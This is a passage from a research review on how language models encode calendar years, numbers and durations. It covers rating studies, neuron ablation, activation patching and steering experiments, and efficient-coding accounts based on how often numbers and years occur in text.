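The best evidence for compression in the ratings comes from a different analysis, in which Li and colleagues moved a five-year window along the timeline and averaged the ratings of the pairs inside it. If the model spaces recent years more widely, it should rate neighbouring years as least similar near its reference year.

A fairly clear minimum appeared in five of the 12 models:

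| Model | Estimated reference year |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2010 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2012 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2020 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 |

The window method doesn't assume a reference year, which makes the agreement on the early twenty-first century more convincing. All the clear cases in which the reference distance fitted years better than numbers also come from the first three models in the table. If only digits mattered, the minimum would fall around 1999 and 2000, where all four digits change at once, but none of the estimates falls there. Digits could still have a smaller effect, because two of them change between 2009 and 2010 and between 2019 and 2020. The method finds only where neighbouring years seem least alike. A logarithm would produce such a minimum, but so would any other curve that is steepest there.

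### Is a fixed reference year of 2025 justified?

Li and colleagues fix the reference year at 2025, which does little harm to the analysis of the ratings. If a model's ratings exactly followed the reference distance with a reference year of 2010, the distance calculated with 2025 would still fit them with an R² of about 0.98. If the true reference year were 2000, the R² would be about 0.94. A good fit with 2025 is therefore hardly any evidence that the model's reference year is 2025. The choice of year matters much more for the neuron curves.

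A model also probably doesn't have just one present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's present through verb tense. They gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". They took the model's current year to be the first year for which the present and future forms were more probable. Across 13 base models (models trained only to predict text), the current year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose data ended in December 2023, it was 2022. That is 12 years later than the ratings suggest for Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same release.

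*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) got yet another result by asking Llama 2 questions whose answers change over time, such as who holds a title. The model's answers matched the facts of 2019 best, although its training data ran to September 2022.

A prompt can move some of these presents more easily than others. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a small model what the current year was, using 351 years from 1900 to 2250. After training with prompts of this kind, the model gave the stated year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but switched tense at that year in only 1.7%. Newer models showed the same gap to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-27B always named the stated year and switched tense there about half the time.

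Year ratings could use the same method, with a prompt stating that the year is 1950. If the minimum moved to about 1950, the ratings would depend on what the model takes to be the present. If the minimum stayed near 2010 or 2020, it would more likely reflect how years appear in the training text.

### Ratings with a movable present

Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, ran a similar test on four models: Qwen3-30B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt contained a short history with dates, a stated current time and one event from the history, with placeholders for all the names. The model rated how close the event was to the current time. The researchers moved the current time along each history, which gave 19,448 combinations of a time and an event.

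In all four models, the ratings peaked at the stated present and fell on both sides, more steeply towards the future. Beyond about 50 years, Qwen3-30B gave almost everything a rating near 0. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini became erratic and sometimes rated very distant events as close to the present.

The models clearly used the stated year, but both dates were in the prompt, so subtracting one from the other would also produce the peak. Zhang and Rayz did not fit a logarithm or any other curve to the decline. The models' erratic ratings at long distances count against a single smooth, compressed scale, though the models may just have had little training on such questions.

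### Why future years seem alike

Li and colleagues found that models rated pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past years. The reference distance can't explain this, because it is symmetric between past and future.

Log distance predicts a difference in this direction. On a logarithmic scale of the year number, 1600 and 1700 are 0.061 apart, while 2350 and 2450 are 0.042 apart. If log distance fully explained the asymmetry, the same asymmetry should appear when the prompt calls the values numbers. Li and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the training text, which describes few events in, say, 2387, so there is little to distinguish that year from 2388.

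The steeper decline towards the future in Zhang and Rayz's ratings is compatible with this, because they compared future events with the present, while Li and colleagues compared future years with each other. A model that treats future years as one unfamiliar group would show both effects.

### A sense of distance or learned associations?

Two years can be similar without being close in time. A person might call 1918 and 2020 similar because of their pandemics, or 1929 and 2008 because of their financial crises. A model that has read about these events could do the same, and its ratings would then partly measure how much the two years have in common in its training text. Neighbouring years share people, technology and news, so these associations alone would make rated similarity fall as years get further apart in time.

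Associations in the training text could also produce the reference year. Recent years have the most text about them, so they are easier to tell apart than years like 1612 and 1613, which few readers could distinguish. The ratings would therefore look compressed towards the remote past even if the model had no scale for temporal distance. The change of tense in van Adrichem and colleagues' study seems to come from associations of this kind. They counted which verb tenses occurred in the same sentences as each year in a model's training data, and the current year estimated from those counts was similar to the one estimated from the model's change of tense.

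A model may also give the answer it predicts a person would give, as the models in Bao and Srikumar's study apparently did. When the researchers removed words that named or judged the situation, the models' preference for the empty evening weakened towards chance, so their answers depended heavily on wording, at least for that illusion.

The ratings alone can't distinguish an internal scale from associations, which might also be how a model acquires such a scale. Asking which of two years is closer to a third would be a more direct test, because the question has a correct answer. If a model compresses the remote past, it should make more errors on remote years than on recent ones, even when the gaps between the years are the same.

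### Weber fractions for numbers

Cacioli used comparisons that have a correct answer. One task was to choose which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger quantity. The 1,500 pairs had ratios from 1.05 to 3. The results give a Weber fraction, the relative difference at which someone can just tell two quantities apart. A Weber fraction of 0.20 means one quantity has to be about 20% larger than the other.

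| Model | Correct | Weber fraction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

The estimates for Llama and Qwen fall within the human range, which Cacioli gives as 0.10 to 0.25. The ratio of the two quantities predicted both models' answers better than the difference between them, as Weber's law requires, but for Mistral the difference was the better predictor. However, the intervals are too wide to conclude much about the sizes of the estimates. Qwen's interval runs from far below the human range to six times the range's upper end, and it includes Mistral's estimate.

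Llama's accuracy across the ratios further weakens the resemblance to people. An ordinary observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 (defined at 75% correct) would get about 57% right on the hardest pairs, where the quantities differ by 5%, and almost 100% on the easiest, where one is three times the other. Llama scored 75% and 89%, so many of its errors probably had nothing to do with how close the quantities were.

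Llama and Qwen were also 99.9% correct when both quantities appeared as digits. Their difficulty therefore seems to be interpreting expressions like "three dozen", and it can be explained without a blurred internal scale for numbers. Mistral scored exactly 50% with digits because it favoured one answer position, which makes its Weber fraction hard to interpret.

### Why models failed to compare durations

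When comparing durations, Llama chose correctly in 47.9% of 900 pairs and Mistral in 47.1%, no better than guessing, so Cacioli could not estimate a Weber fraction for time. In both models' activations, the distances between durations look roughly logarithmic, so Cacioli concludes that such geometry does not guarantee that a model can compare durations.

Mistral's result adds little, since the model couldn't compare digits in this format either. Llama's failure is more informative, but Cacioli points out that it may come from difficulty converting units. To compare one year with 200 days, a model has to put both on a common scale. Cacioli acknowledges that not running the planned version in seconds weakens the conclusion.

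Later work makes the unit explanation more plausible. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied comparisons such as 110 cm with 1.2 m. Models made systematic errors when the two quantities were close. Separate cues from the number and the unit predicted their choices better than a conversion to a shared scale did. Such cues would conflict for 90 minutes and two hours, because 90 is larger than 2 but an hour is longer than a minute. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so durations within a factor of three of each other would often be close enough to cause this kind of error.

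The version in seconds would not have settled the question either, because a model could compare 5,400 and 7,200 as plain numbers, which Llama does almost perfectly, and ignore that they are durations. A better test would leave out the numbers and ask, for instance, whether boiling an egg or roasting a chicken takes longer. With enough activities of known length, researchers could check whether errors depend on the ratio of the two durations. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or a repeat of the year ratings, on the strongest models of late 2026.

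## Interventions: whether the model uses the temporal code

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a code is to intervene on its activations. Researchers have done this for dates, numbers and temporal horizons, and many of these interventions change the output. But none of the experiments tests whether the logarithmic spacing affects the output.

### Ablation, patching and steering

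Ablation removes something from the computation. The crudest version sets one neuron's activation to zero. To ablate a direction d (a vector of length 1) in the residual stream h, one can replace the coordinate along d with its average. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent which language they are writing in, uses this formula, where μ is the average activation:

h(new) = h − [(h − μ) · d] d

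Full patching copies a token's whole residual stream at one layer from one run into another. Suppose one prompt ends with "this afternoon" and the other with "in five years". The copied vector carries the longer horizon, but also the wording and anything else that differs between the prompts. Directional patching copies only the coordinate along d. In Gupta and Shenk's version, d is the difference between the average "long" and the average "short" activation, scaled to length 1, and

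h(patched) = h(short) + [h(long) · d − h(short) · d] d

If the coordinate is 2 in the short run and 7 in the long run, the patch adds 5 units of d and does not change anything at right angles to d. Steering does not require a second run, because the researcher chooses the strength α and adds α·d.

Any large enough shift in a model's activations can disturb its output, so a good experiment also shifts them by the same amount in random directions. If shifting along d changes the answer much more than the random shifts do, then later layers respond to the coordinate along d, at the layer and token tested, for that question.

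If an intervention has no effect, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or its answer may have been too certain for a small change to shift. The researcher may also have picked a direction that predicts the quantity well but that later layers don't use.

### Pinning and removing single time neurons

In October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7B prompts stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They ran the prompts repeatedly, each time fixing neuron 3,610 in layer 19, whose activation varies with release date, at a different value on every token. For all three works, changing this neuron alone changed the model's prediction.

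This is direct evidence that the neuron can influence a date. It doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the neuron, because some of the fixed values may lie outside its usual range. In principle, the values at which the predicted decade changes would also show the neuron's scale. Equal steps per decade would suggest a linear code, while steps that shrink towards the past would suggest a compressed one. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't measure this, and three prompts would be too few.

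They also set single neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles about places and recent entertainment, then listed the ten contexts in which the loss rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. For neuron 9,387 in layer 18, the largest rise was 2.25, so the correct token's probability fell to about a tenth of its former value. For neuron 3,610, the largest rise was 1.08, so the probability fell to about a third.

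Of the 20 tokens listed for the two time neurons, 16 belong to the titles of songs, albums or other works, two to people's names and two to years. Seven of the ten contexts for neuron 9,387 contain a date from 1991 to 1993, which suggests that it doesn't simply respond to pop music. In one of them, the model has to predict the name of an album from which a single was released in June 1993, and the year should help it predict the name. The neuron may supply a date that the model uses to recall a title, or it may respond to early-1990s music in particular.

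The lists show only the worst cases and include no average loss or comparison with arbitrary neurons. Gurnee and Tegmark also ablated two space neurons on the same articles, which mostly impaired predictions of climate classifications and statements about Europe, so the choice of text alone doesn't explain the concentration on music. Nobody appears to have run similar tests on the temporal-preferential neurons that Li and colleagues describe as logarithmic.

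### How GPT-2 picks a later year

A few months earlier, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) had traced one computation about years through a whole model. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and the prompts were sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. On average, the model assigned 81.7 percentage points more total probability to later years than to the starting year or earlier ones.

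The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible. They chose one route through the model, such as from an MLP directly to the output, and fed it activations from a sentence whose start year ended in 01. If the model then gave more probability to years before 1732, that route had been carrying information about the 32 in 1732.

The search led to seven of the model's 144 attention heads and the MLPs of the last four layers. The division of labour is fairly clear:

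1. The heads attend to the "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence.
2. The first of the four MLPs mostly passes information on to the other three.
3. The last three MLPs raise the probability of years after 32. The final one favours roughly the next fifty years, which limits how long the event can last.

When only this circuit received the true start year and the rest of the model received "01", GPT-2 kept about nine-tenths of its performance. When the inputs were swapped, GPT-2 gave wrong years 36.6 percentage points more probability than correct ones.

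Several neurons in the second-to-last layer's MLP do the comparison together. The researchers could patch most of that MLP's 3,072 neurons with almost no effect. Each important neuron makes some years more likely and others less likely, and ten of them jointly approximate "later than".

Hanna and colleagues also found that, in two dimensions, the activations entering the MLPs lie along an arc from the earliest start year to the latest. Removing those dimensions hardly changed the output, which suggests that the MLPs do not rely on the arc for the order of the years. Erasing the linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the difference only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. The MLPs might instead use the identity of the start year and look up which years follow it. The researchers leave open whether the circuit works partly as a memorised table.

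The circuit also handles most of the computation for a price that "ranges from $1732 to $17", so it isn't specific to time. It also activates when the correct number is smaller. GPT-2 chose larger numbers for events that ended in 1732 and started in 17-something, and for spans of years BC, where the later year has the smaller number. This is good evidence that a model can use the order of years. But the task doesn't require the model to represent how far apart the years are, so the results aren't evidence for or against a logarithmic scale.

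### Changing a date inside the model

In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) tried to shift the release dates that Llama-2-7B gives for songs, films and books. He fitted a three-dimensional curve to the model's activations on these works, with a point for every year from 1950 to 2020. He then added a multiple of the vector for a target year to the activation at the last token of a title, and measured the probability that the model would complete the release date to within two years of the target. He did this for 1,400 works at every layer.

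The steering had some success and worked best between layers 8 and 14. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, although a probe could still decode the date from those later layers about as well as before. A researcher who tested only layer 25 would have found an accurate probe but no steering effect, and might have concluded that the model does not use the date code.

The likely explanation is that attention heads have already copied the date from the title to the end of the prompt, where the model writes the year, so changing it at the title no longer affects the answer. Neuron 3,610 can still matter in layer 19 of the same model because Gurnee and Tegmark held it fixed on every token, including the last.

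An ordinary probe is trained to predict the calendar year, whereas Modell's method finds the smooth function of the date that the activations predict best. At every layer, that function was very close to the calendar year itself. This is some evidence against strong compression between 1950 and 2020, though his smoothing rule penalises curvature and so favours straight lines. The steering experiment had no straight-line comparison and did not test any particular formula for the code.

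A shared curve for all works may capture only part of how a model uses dates. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that change over time, using pairs of prompts that named different years. Copying the residual stream at the last token of the subject from one run to the other moved four models towards the correct answer for the copied year. Applying a general shift between the two years, estimated from other subjects, recovered at most about a quarter of that effect. Most of what the year changed at that token was specific to the subject, so a model may use a date heavily while hardly using a general "year" direction there.

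Van Adrichem and colleagues studied how tense changes after phrases like "In 1960 there". To avoid choosing a direction in advance, they trained a single direction in OLMo2-7B so that swapping its coordinate between two prompts would also swap the tense. They found a working direction at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. They could not find one in an untrained copy of the model, and random directions did not swap the tense.

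The model evidently uses this direction to choose between past and non-past tense. Replacing 1600 with 1900 should therefore leave "was" in place, however far apart the two years lie along the direction. Coordinates taken from four-digit numbers that weren't dates also worked over 90% of the time in the early layers, so the direction responds to numbers that look like years. The model doesn't use it for every question about time. When the researchers asked the model directly for the current year, they found no consistent route through the layers. Edits to the weights that moved the change of tense to within six years of a target barely changed the year the model stated.

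*On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a related test on audio models. It fitted a path through the activations for events at different points in a recording, then shifted the activations of the tokens naming an event along that path. The models' answers moved towards "before" or "after" accordingly. The path represents an event's position as a fraction of the recording, not in seconds.

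### Number size: a strong geometry with little effect

Of these researchers, only Cacioli has both intervened on a code with a measured logarithmic geometry and compared layers where that geometry is weak with layers where it is strong. The code represents numbers, not durations. He shifted the model's activations along a direction fitted to the logarithm of a number while the model compared expressions such as "three dozen", and he used ten random directions as controls.

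| Model | Layer | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 4.1 times |
| Llama-3-8B | 23 (strongest geometry) | 1.2 times |
| Mistral-7B | 13 | 2.9 times |
| Mistral-7B | 22 (strongest geometry) | 2.3 times |

In Llama, the shift has little effect at the layer with the clearest logarithmic geometry. Cacioli suggests that early layers represent magnitude in a form the model uses for the comparison, while late layers organise it for predicting later text. By this measure, the contrast is much weaker in Mistral.

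Even at layer 5, the shift changed the probability of an answer by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The analysis was also exploratory. In the preregistered test, the model compared plain digits and was already so accurate that there was almost no room for a change.

The direction is poorly determined. Cacioli fitted it to 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where infinitely many directions fit perfectly. The same activations would also perfectly fit the plain values or 26 random labels. As a check, he required the main direction of variation among the 26 averages to have a correlation above 0.80 with the logarithm. But these 26 numbers correlate with their logarithms at 0.76, so passing the check shows that the direction follows size but is only weak evidence that the scale is logarithmic rather than linear.

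The result at layer 23 doesn't show that the model makes no use of the late geometry. Cacioli notes that later layers might read magnitude nonlinearly or from several directions at once. If the shift applied only to the number tokens, it might also have come too late, as in Modell's experiment.

### Patching short and long horizons

For durations, the main evidence comes from Gupta and Shenk, who patched activations from sentences with a long time horizon into matching sentences with a short one. Full patching had a larger effect in later layers in all seven models. This is expected because fewer layers remain to dilute a later change.

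The more useful measure is the share of the full effect that directional patching reproduces with a single direction. In Pythia-12B and Gemma2-2B, this share falls steeply with depth. Gupta and Shenk think that full patching in late layers increasingly carries over wording, position and length along with the horizon. The other models don't share this pattern. In Qwen3-8B, the share rises with depth for explicit sentences, and several models show hardly any trend.

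In Llama-3.1-8B, directional patching changed the output by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of only 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ in the other models. Yet full patching worked normally, and this model has one of the two best logarithmic fits of the seven. Gupta and Shenk suggest that either the model uses a quite different direction or something went wrong with the scaling in that run, and they say the experiment needs repeating. Until it is repeated, the directional patching result shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model using the temporal code.

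The researchers measured the logarithmic curve along the direction of a probe, but patched along the difference between the two averages. These directions can be quite different, because a probe may put a lot of weight on a dimension that varies little but separates the classes cleanly, while the difference between averages is largest in the dimensions where the activations change most. So even in the models with a clear effect, the patching didn't test the direction that showed the curve.

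The output measure is also fairly loose, because the next-token probabilities after a sentence about putting money into savings "in five years" can shift for many reasons that don't involve planning. A decision that depends on the time horizon, such as choosing between a savings account and shares, would better measure whether the model uses the temporal code.

### Heads that encode the horizon and heads that matter

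Gupta and Shenk next patched one component at a time and counted those that changed a normalised score by at least 0.01. In the Qwen and Llama models, 72% to 89% of the MLPs met this threshold, but only 3% to 10% of the attention heads did. In Pythia-12B, all of the MLPs and 27% of the heads met it. Gemma2-2B was the exception, with 19% of the MLPs and 17% of the heads. Gupta and Shenk conclude that the MLPs carry most of the temporal signal and the heads add to it.

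This comparison favours the MLPs, because each layer has only one MLP but many heads. The first MLP alone accounts for 10% to 17% of the total effect in the Qwen models, and patching it changes the whole representation of the input words. The researchers also patched each MLP as a unit, so the result doesn't identify specific neurons.

They ranked every attention head by how well a probe could read the horizon from its output, and again by how much patching it changed the model's output. The two rankings were only weakly related, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.31 in six models and 0.04 in Gemma. For explicit sentences, the top tens of the two rankings shared no heads in six of the seven models and one head in Qwen3-1.7B. For implicit sentences, they shared between zero and three heads.

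The ten heads that rank highest for encoding the horizon and the ten that rank highest for using it barely overlap, but this doesn't show that the model encodes the horizon in one set of heads and uses it in another. The models have between 208 and 1,600 heads, so two unrelated lists of ten would share less than half a head on average. The near-zero overlap means only that the two rankings are close to unrelated at the top.

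Nearly all the heads encode the horizon. A probe on the typical head in each model classifies it correctly 93% to 98% of the time. The ten best heads are therefore only slightly better than hundreds of others, and most of the heads that matter causally probably encode the horizon very well too. The mismatch between the lists is still a useful warning against relying on the most accurate probes to find the parts of a model that matter causally. In Pythia-12B, the mismatch also depends somewhat on the cut-off, because the lists largely agree when components with very small effects are counted.

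Single-head patching can miss heads that do the same job, because if two heads both supply the horizon, removing either one may change little. In the Qwen models, the head rankings from patching and ablation differed more as the models got larger, which Gupta and Shenk attribute to this kind of redundancy.

### Steering along a line or along a curve

If a model arranges a quantity along a curve, a straight push may take the activations through regions they never normally occupy. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u is the position along the curve. Then they moved from one answer to another in two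 ways, with t running from 0 to 1:

- straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁
- along the curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

The weekdays form a loop. Steering along it from Monday to Thursday took the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight line cut across the middle, and the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". To quantify the difference, they added up how far the output probabilities strayed from the model's normal outputs along each path, a quantity they call energy:

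| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test backwards, searching for activations that would make the output pass smoothly from one answer to the next. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the curved arrangement affects behaviour. But the activations come from layer 28 of 32, so the tests mostly concern the answer the model is about to give. They did not test whether the spacing along any of the curves is logarithmic.

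Gupta and Shenk applied the method to horizons and got a different result. In nine of 14 combinations of model and sentence type, the energies of the two paths differed by at most 0.0005. The curve had a large advantage only in Gemma2-2B with implicit sentences. They recommend straight-line steering and take the result as further evidence that the horizon is close to linearly encoded.

That inference is doubtful because of how they read the output. They let the model continue to its last layer and applied the probe there rather than using generated text, which gave them only a probability that the horizon is long. Any path from short to long has to pass through much the same probabilities, whereas a path between two weekdays can visit the wrong days. The test could therefore hardly have detected teleportation between, say, next month and a century. Since the ten durations follow a winding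 path in the activations, the agreement between the two kinds of steering probably reflects the readout more than the code.

### An experiment on the logarithmic form

If swapping coordinates between two natural runs has an effect, the model uses the coordinate, but the swap can't show whether the scale is logarithmic or linear. The model produced both coordinates itself, so the swap inserts the right value for a year whether the codes for a day and a year are 0 and 2.56 or 1 and 365.

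Adding the same amount at different starting points would be more informative. A fixed shift multiplies the duration on a logarithmic scale and adds a fixed number of days on a linear one. Suppose researchers find the shift that makes the model treat 10 days as 20, and then apply exactly that shift to longer durations. The predictions are:

| Original duration | Logarithmic code | Power law, p = 0.5 | Linear code |
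|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| 100 days | 200 days | 128 days | 110 days |
| 1,000 days | 2,000 days | 1,085 days | 1,010 days |

To measure the model's estimate of the duration, the researchers could describe an activity without stating how long it lasts and ask whether it will be finished within N days. They would vary N to find the point at which "yes" and "no" are equally probable, with and without the shift. Asking the model to name a duration instead would tend to produce conventional answers like a day, a week, a month or a year, which could make a linear code look compressed.

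As with the probes, unevenly spaced durations would help rule out a code that represents only the order of durations. With such a code, the same shift might move a three-day job to four days but a one-year job to ten years. The researchers should choose the direction, layer and token on one set of activities and test them on another, keep the shift within the normal range of activations, and repeat everything with random directions of the same length. If the shift had no effect even at 10 days, the experiment would provide no evidence about the code's form.

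The test would need only a small change for calendar years. If the reference year is 2025, a shift that moves 2015 to 2005 doubles its distance from 2025. Under Li and colleagues' formula, the same shift should move 1925 to 1825, rather than to 1915 as it would under a linear code.

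## How often numbers and years occur in text, and the efficient-coding explanation

Small numbers occur in text far more often than large ones, and recent years far more often than remote ones. If the efficient coding hypothesis applies to language models, they compress large numbers and remote years because those occur less often in text. The hypothesis makes numerical predictions, which we can compare with counts of numbers and years in real text and with the measured compression.

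### From frequencies to a logarithm

The classic evidence comes from flies. Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, compared the responses of certain neurons in the fly's eye with how often each level of contrast occurs in natural scenes. The response curve approximately followed the cumulative distribution of natural contrasts, so a contrast higher than 70% of those in nature produced about 70% of the full response. The response therefore changed fastest over the most common contrasts.

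Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, apply the same reasoning to numbers. Suppose a model gives each number n a position φ(n) on a scale from 0 to 1, and errors of a fixed size σ blur every position. Neighbouring numbers are easier to tell apart where the scale is steeper, so the number of distinguishable levels near n is proportional to φ′(n)/σ. If p(n) is how often n occurs, the best scale maximises

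∫ p(n) · log(φ′(n)/σ) dn, subject to ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1

The scale has a fixed length, so making it steeper in one place makes it flatter elsewhere. A little extra slope at n brings a gain of p(n)/φ′(n) per unit of added slope. At the optimum this ratio is the same for every n, since otherwise moving slope from one number to another would bring a further gain. So φ′(n) is proportional to p(n), and φ(n) is the share of all occurrences that are n or smaller.

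If the frequency of a number n is proportional to 1/n, and the slope of the scale at n is proportional to that frequency, adding up the slopes gives log n. The ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 then have the same total frequency, so each takes up a third of a scale from 1 to 1,000.

This derivation predicts a position that rises steadily with n. In 17 open models, Wu and colleagues found neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily with the number, but also bell-shaped neurons, which respond most to a number in the middle of the range. Bell-shaped neurons made up between 0% and 43% of the 30 best-tuned neurons in each model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models only partly follow the prediction. That may be too harsh, because a population of bell-shaped neurons can also be efficient. In *Implicit encoding of prior probabilities in optimal neural populations* (2010), Ganguli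 and Simoncelli calculated that the best density of cells in such a population is a power of the stimulus's frequency.

### Integers from 1 to 1,000

Cacioli extracted every integer from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. There were 6,046,515 of them, and their frequency fell roughly as n^−0.773. Putting this into the derivation gives

φ(n) = (n^0.227 − 1) / (1000^0.227 − 1)

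so the code should be a power law with an exponent of 0.227. The table shows where 10 and 100 would lie on the way from 1 to 1,000 for this and other frequencies:

| Frequency of n | Position of 10 | Position of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all numbers | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| n^−0.5 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| n^−0.773 (Cacioli's count) | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 1/n (logarithmic code) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| n^−1.5 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

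Cacioli, citing a 2014 paper by Ganguli and Simoncelli, argues that any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 produces approximately logarithmic compression. All these codes are compressed, but as the exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the position of 10 moves from 7% to 71% of the way along the scale. Only exponents close to 1 give a roughly logarithmic code.

Cacioli measured a Stevens exponent of about 0.01 in the models, which would put 10 at 0.33 and 100 at 0.66. So the models compress numbers more strongly than the simple theory predicts from his count. The true gap may be even larger, because every model had the same exponent of 0.01, which could be the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed.

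The measurements by AlQuabeh and colleagues make the mismatch less clear. The predicted code would give a ratio of 1.69 between successive gaps in their tests. All six models had lower ratios with PCA, meaning stronger compression than predicted, but five of the six had higher ratios with PLS, meaning weaker compression.

### Which text, and which numbers?

The frequency exponent is also uncertain. Cacioli reports that the first digits in his count agree with Benford's law to within one or two percentage points. Under Benford's law, which follows from frequencies proportional to 1/n, about 30% of numbers start with 1. But a smooth power law with an exponent of 0.773 would give only about 26%. The actual counts must therefore depart from the fitted curve, and the exponent only roughly summarizes them.

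Other counts give quite different exponents. In December 2004, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira used Google to count the web pages containing each number (*Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*). The page counts fell as n^−1.3 for numbers that don't end in zero, but only as n^−0.5 for powers of ten. The number 1,000 appeared on 154 million pages, while 777, itself unusually popular, appeared on 13.6 million. A code that followed the frequencies exactly would have a jump at every popular number, but none of the smooth formulas has these jumps.

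In books, the decline is steeper. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted the number words from 1 to 99 in Google Books for six languages and found that frequency falls roughly as 1/n². Numbers written as digits followed a very similar pattern. With the English exponent of 2.05, efficient coding would put 10 about 92% of the way from 1 to 99, whereas a logarithm puts it halfway. The theory therefore predicts too little compression from Cacioli's count and far too much from the count of books. A language model's training data mixes both kinds of text with computer code and other material.

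The way people think about numbers may also affect how often numbers occur in text. Pajot and colleagues argue that it largely determines the frequencies of number words. In an earlier study, they concluded that the environment and the notation could not fully explain why larger numbers occur less often, and that Weber's law in human perception must be part of the cause. If so, a language model with a logarithmic code may have inherited it from the people who wrote its training text.

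### What counts as a good code?

The derivation assumes that the best code carries the most information. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, point out that other goals can lead to very different codes. They reanalysed Laughlin's fly data and found that a code minimising the average square root of the error fitted the responses better than one maximising information, with a typical discrepancy of 0.015 rather than 0.051.

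For numbers, the choice of goal matters as much as the frequencies do. Suppose an error costs its size raised to the power r. Errors are inversely proportional to the slope of the scale, so the best code minimises ∫ p(n)/φ′(n)^r dn, which gives

φ′(n) ∝ p(n)^(1/(1+r))

As r approaches zero, the code approaches the information-maximising one. With r = 1, frequencies proportional to 1/n give a square-root code, while a logarithmic code requires frequencies proportional to 1/n², similar to those in books. If relative error matters instead, so that mistaking 100 for 110 is as bad as mistaking 10 for 11, Cacioli's count gives a power-law code with an exponent of 0.227/(1 + r). For squared relative error (r = 2), the exponent is 0.076, much closer to what he measured.

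With this much freedom, it is easy to find a version of efficient coding that predicts a logarithm. A convincing test would fix the goal in advance. Language models are trained to give high probability to the correct next token, but nobody appears to have derived the best number code for that goal from how numbers are used in real text.

### How often text mentions each year

Texts mention years near the present most often. In *Computing historical consciousness*, Pollmann and Baayen (2001) counted mentions of years in ten collections of newspaper text in six languages. In every collection, the number of mentions was inversely proportional to the year's distance from the present. This pattern hardly depended on the language, the culture or the date of the collection. The decline changed at a distance of about 50 years and followed a different course beyond that.

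This is just the distribution that would produce the formula Li and colleagues fitted to their neurons and similarity ratings. If a year x occurs in proportion to 1/(R − x), the best slope is also proportional to 1/(R − x), and adding up the slopes gives

φ(x) = a − b·log(R − x)

The theory therefore explains more about years than about integers, since it accounts for both the logarithm and the reference year. But a code that matched the newspaper frequencies should also bend about 50 years back, where the decline in frequency changes.

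On the web pages that Dorogovtsev and colleagues counted, 2004 was by far the most common year, appearing on 3.03 billion of about 8 billion pages. The number of pages mentioning an earlier year n fell off as (2005 − n)^−1.2, slightly faster than in the newspapers. Mentions of a year seem to decline more slowly in books. The blog post *Presentism* quotes a Google Books study that found that mentions of 1951 soared in that year, stayed high for three years and then halved over the next fifteen. If frequency were proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance in years, mentions would have fallen to a sixth over those fifteen years. A frequency proportional to 1/(d + 12) would match that one example.

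These differences would have a large effect on the code. The table shows how much of the scale for the past 500 years (from d = 1 to d = 500) would go to the most recent 10 and 100 years:

| Frequency of a year d years ago | Most recent 10 years | Most recent 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all years | 2% | 20% |
| 1/(d + 12) | 14% | 59% |
| 1/d | 37% | 74% |
| d^−1.2 | 52% | 85% |

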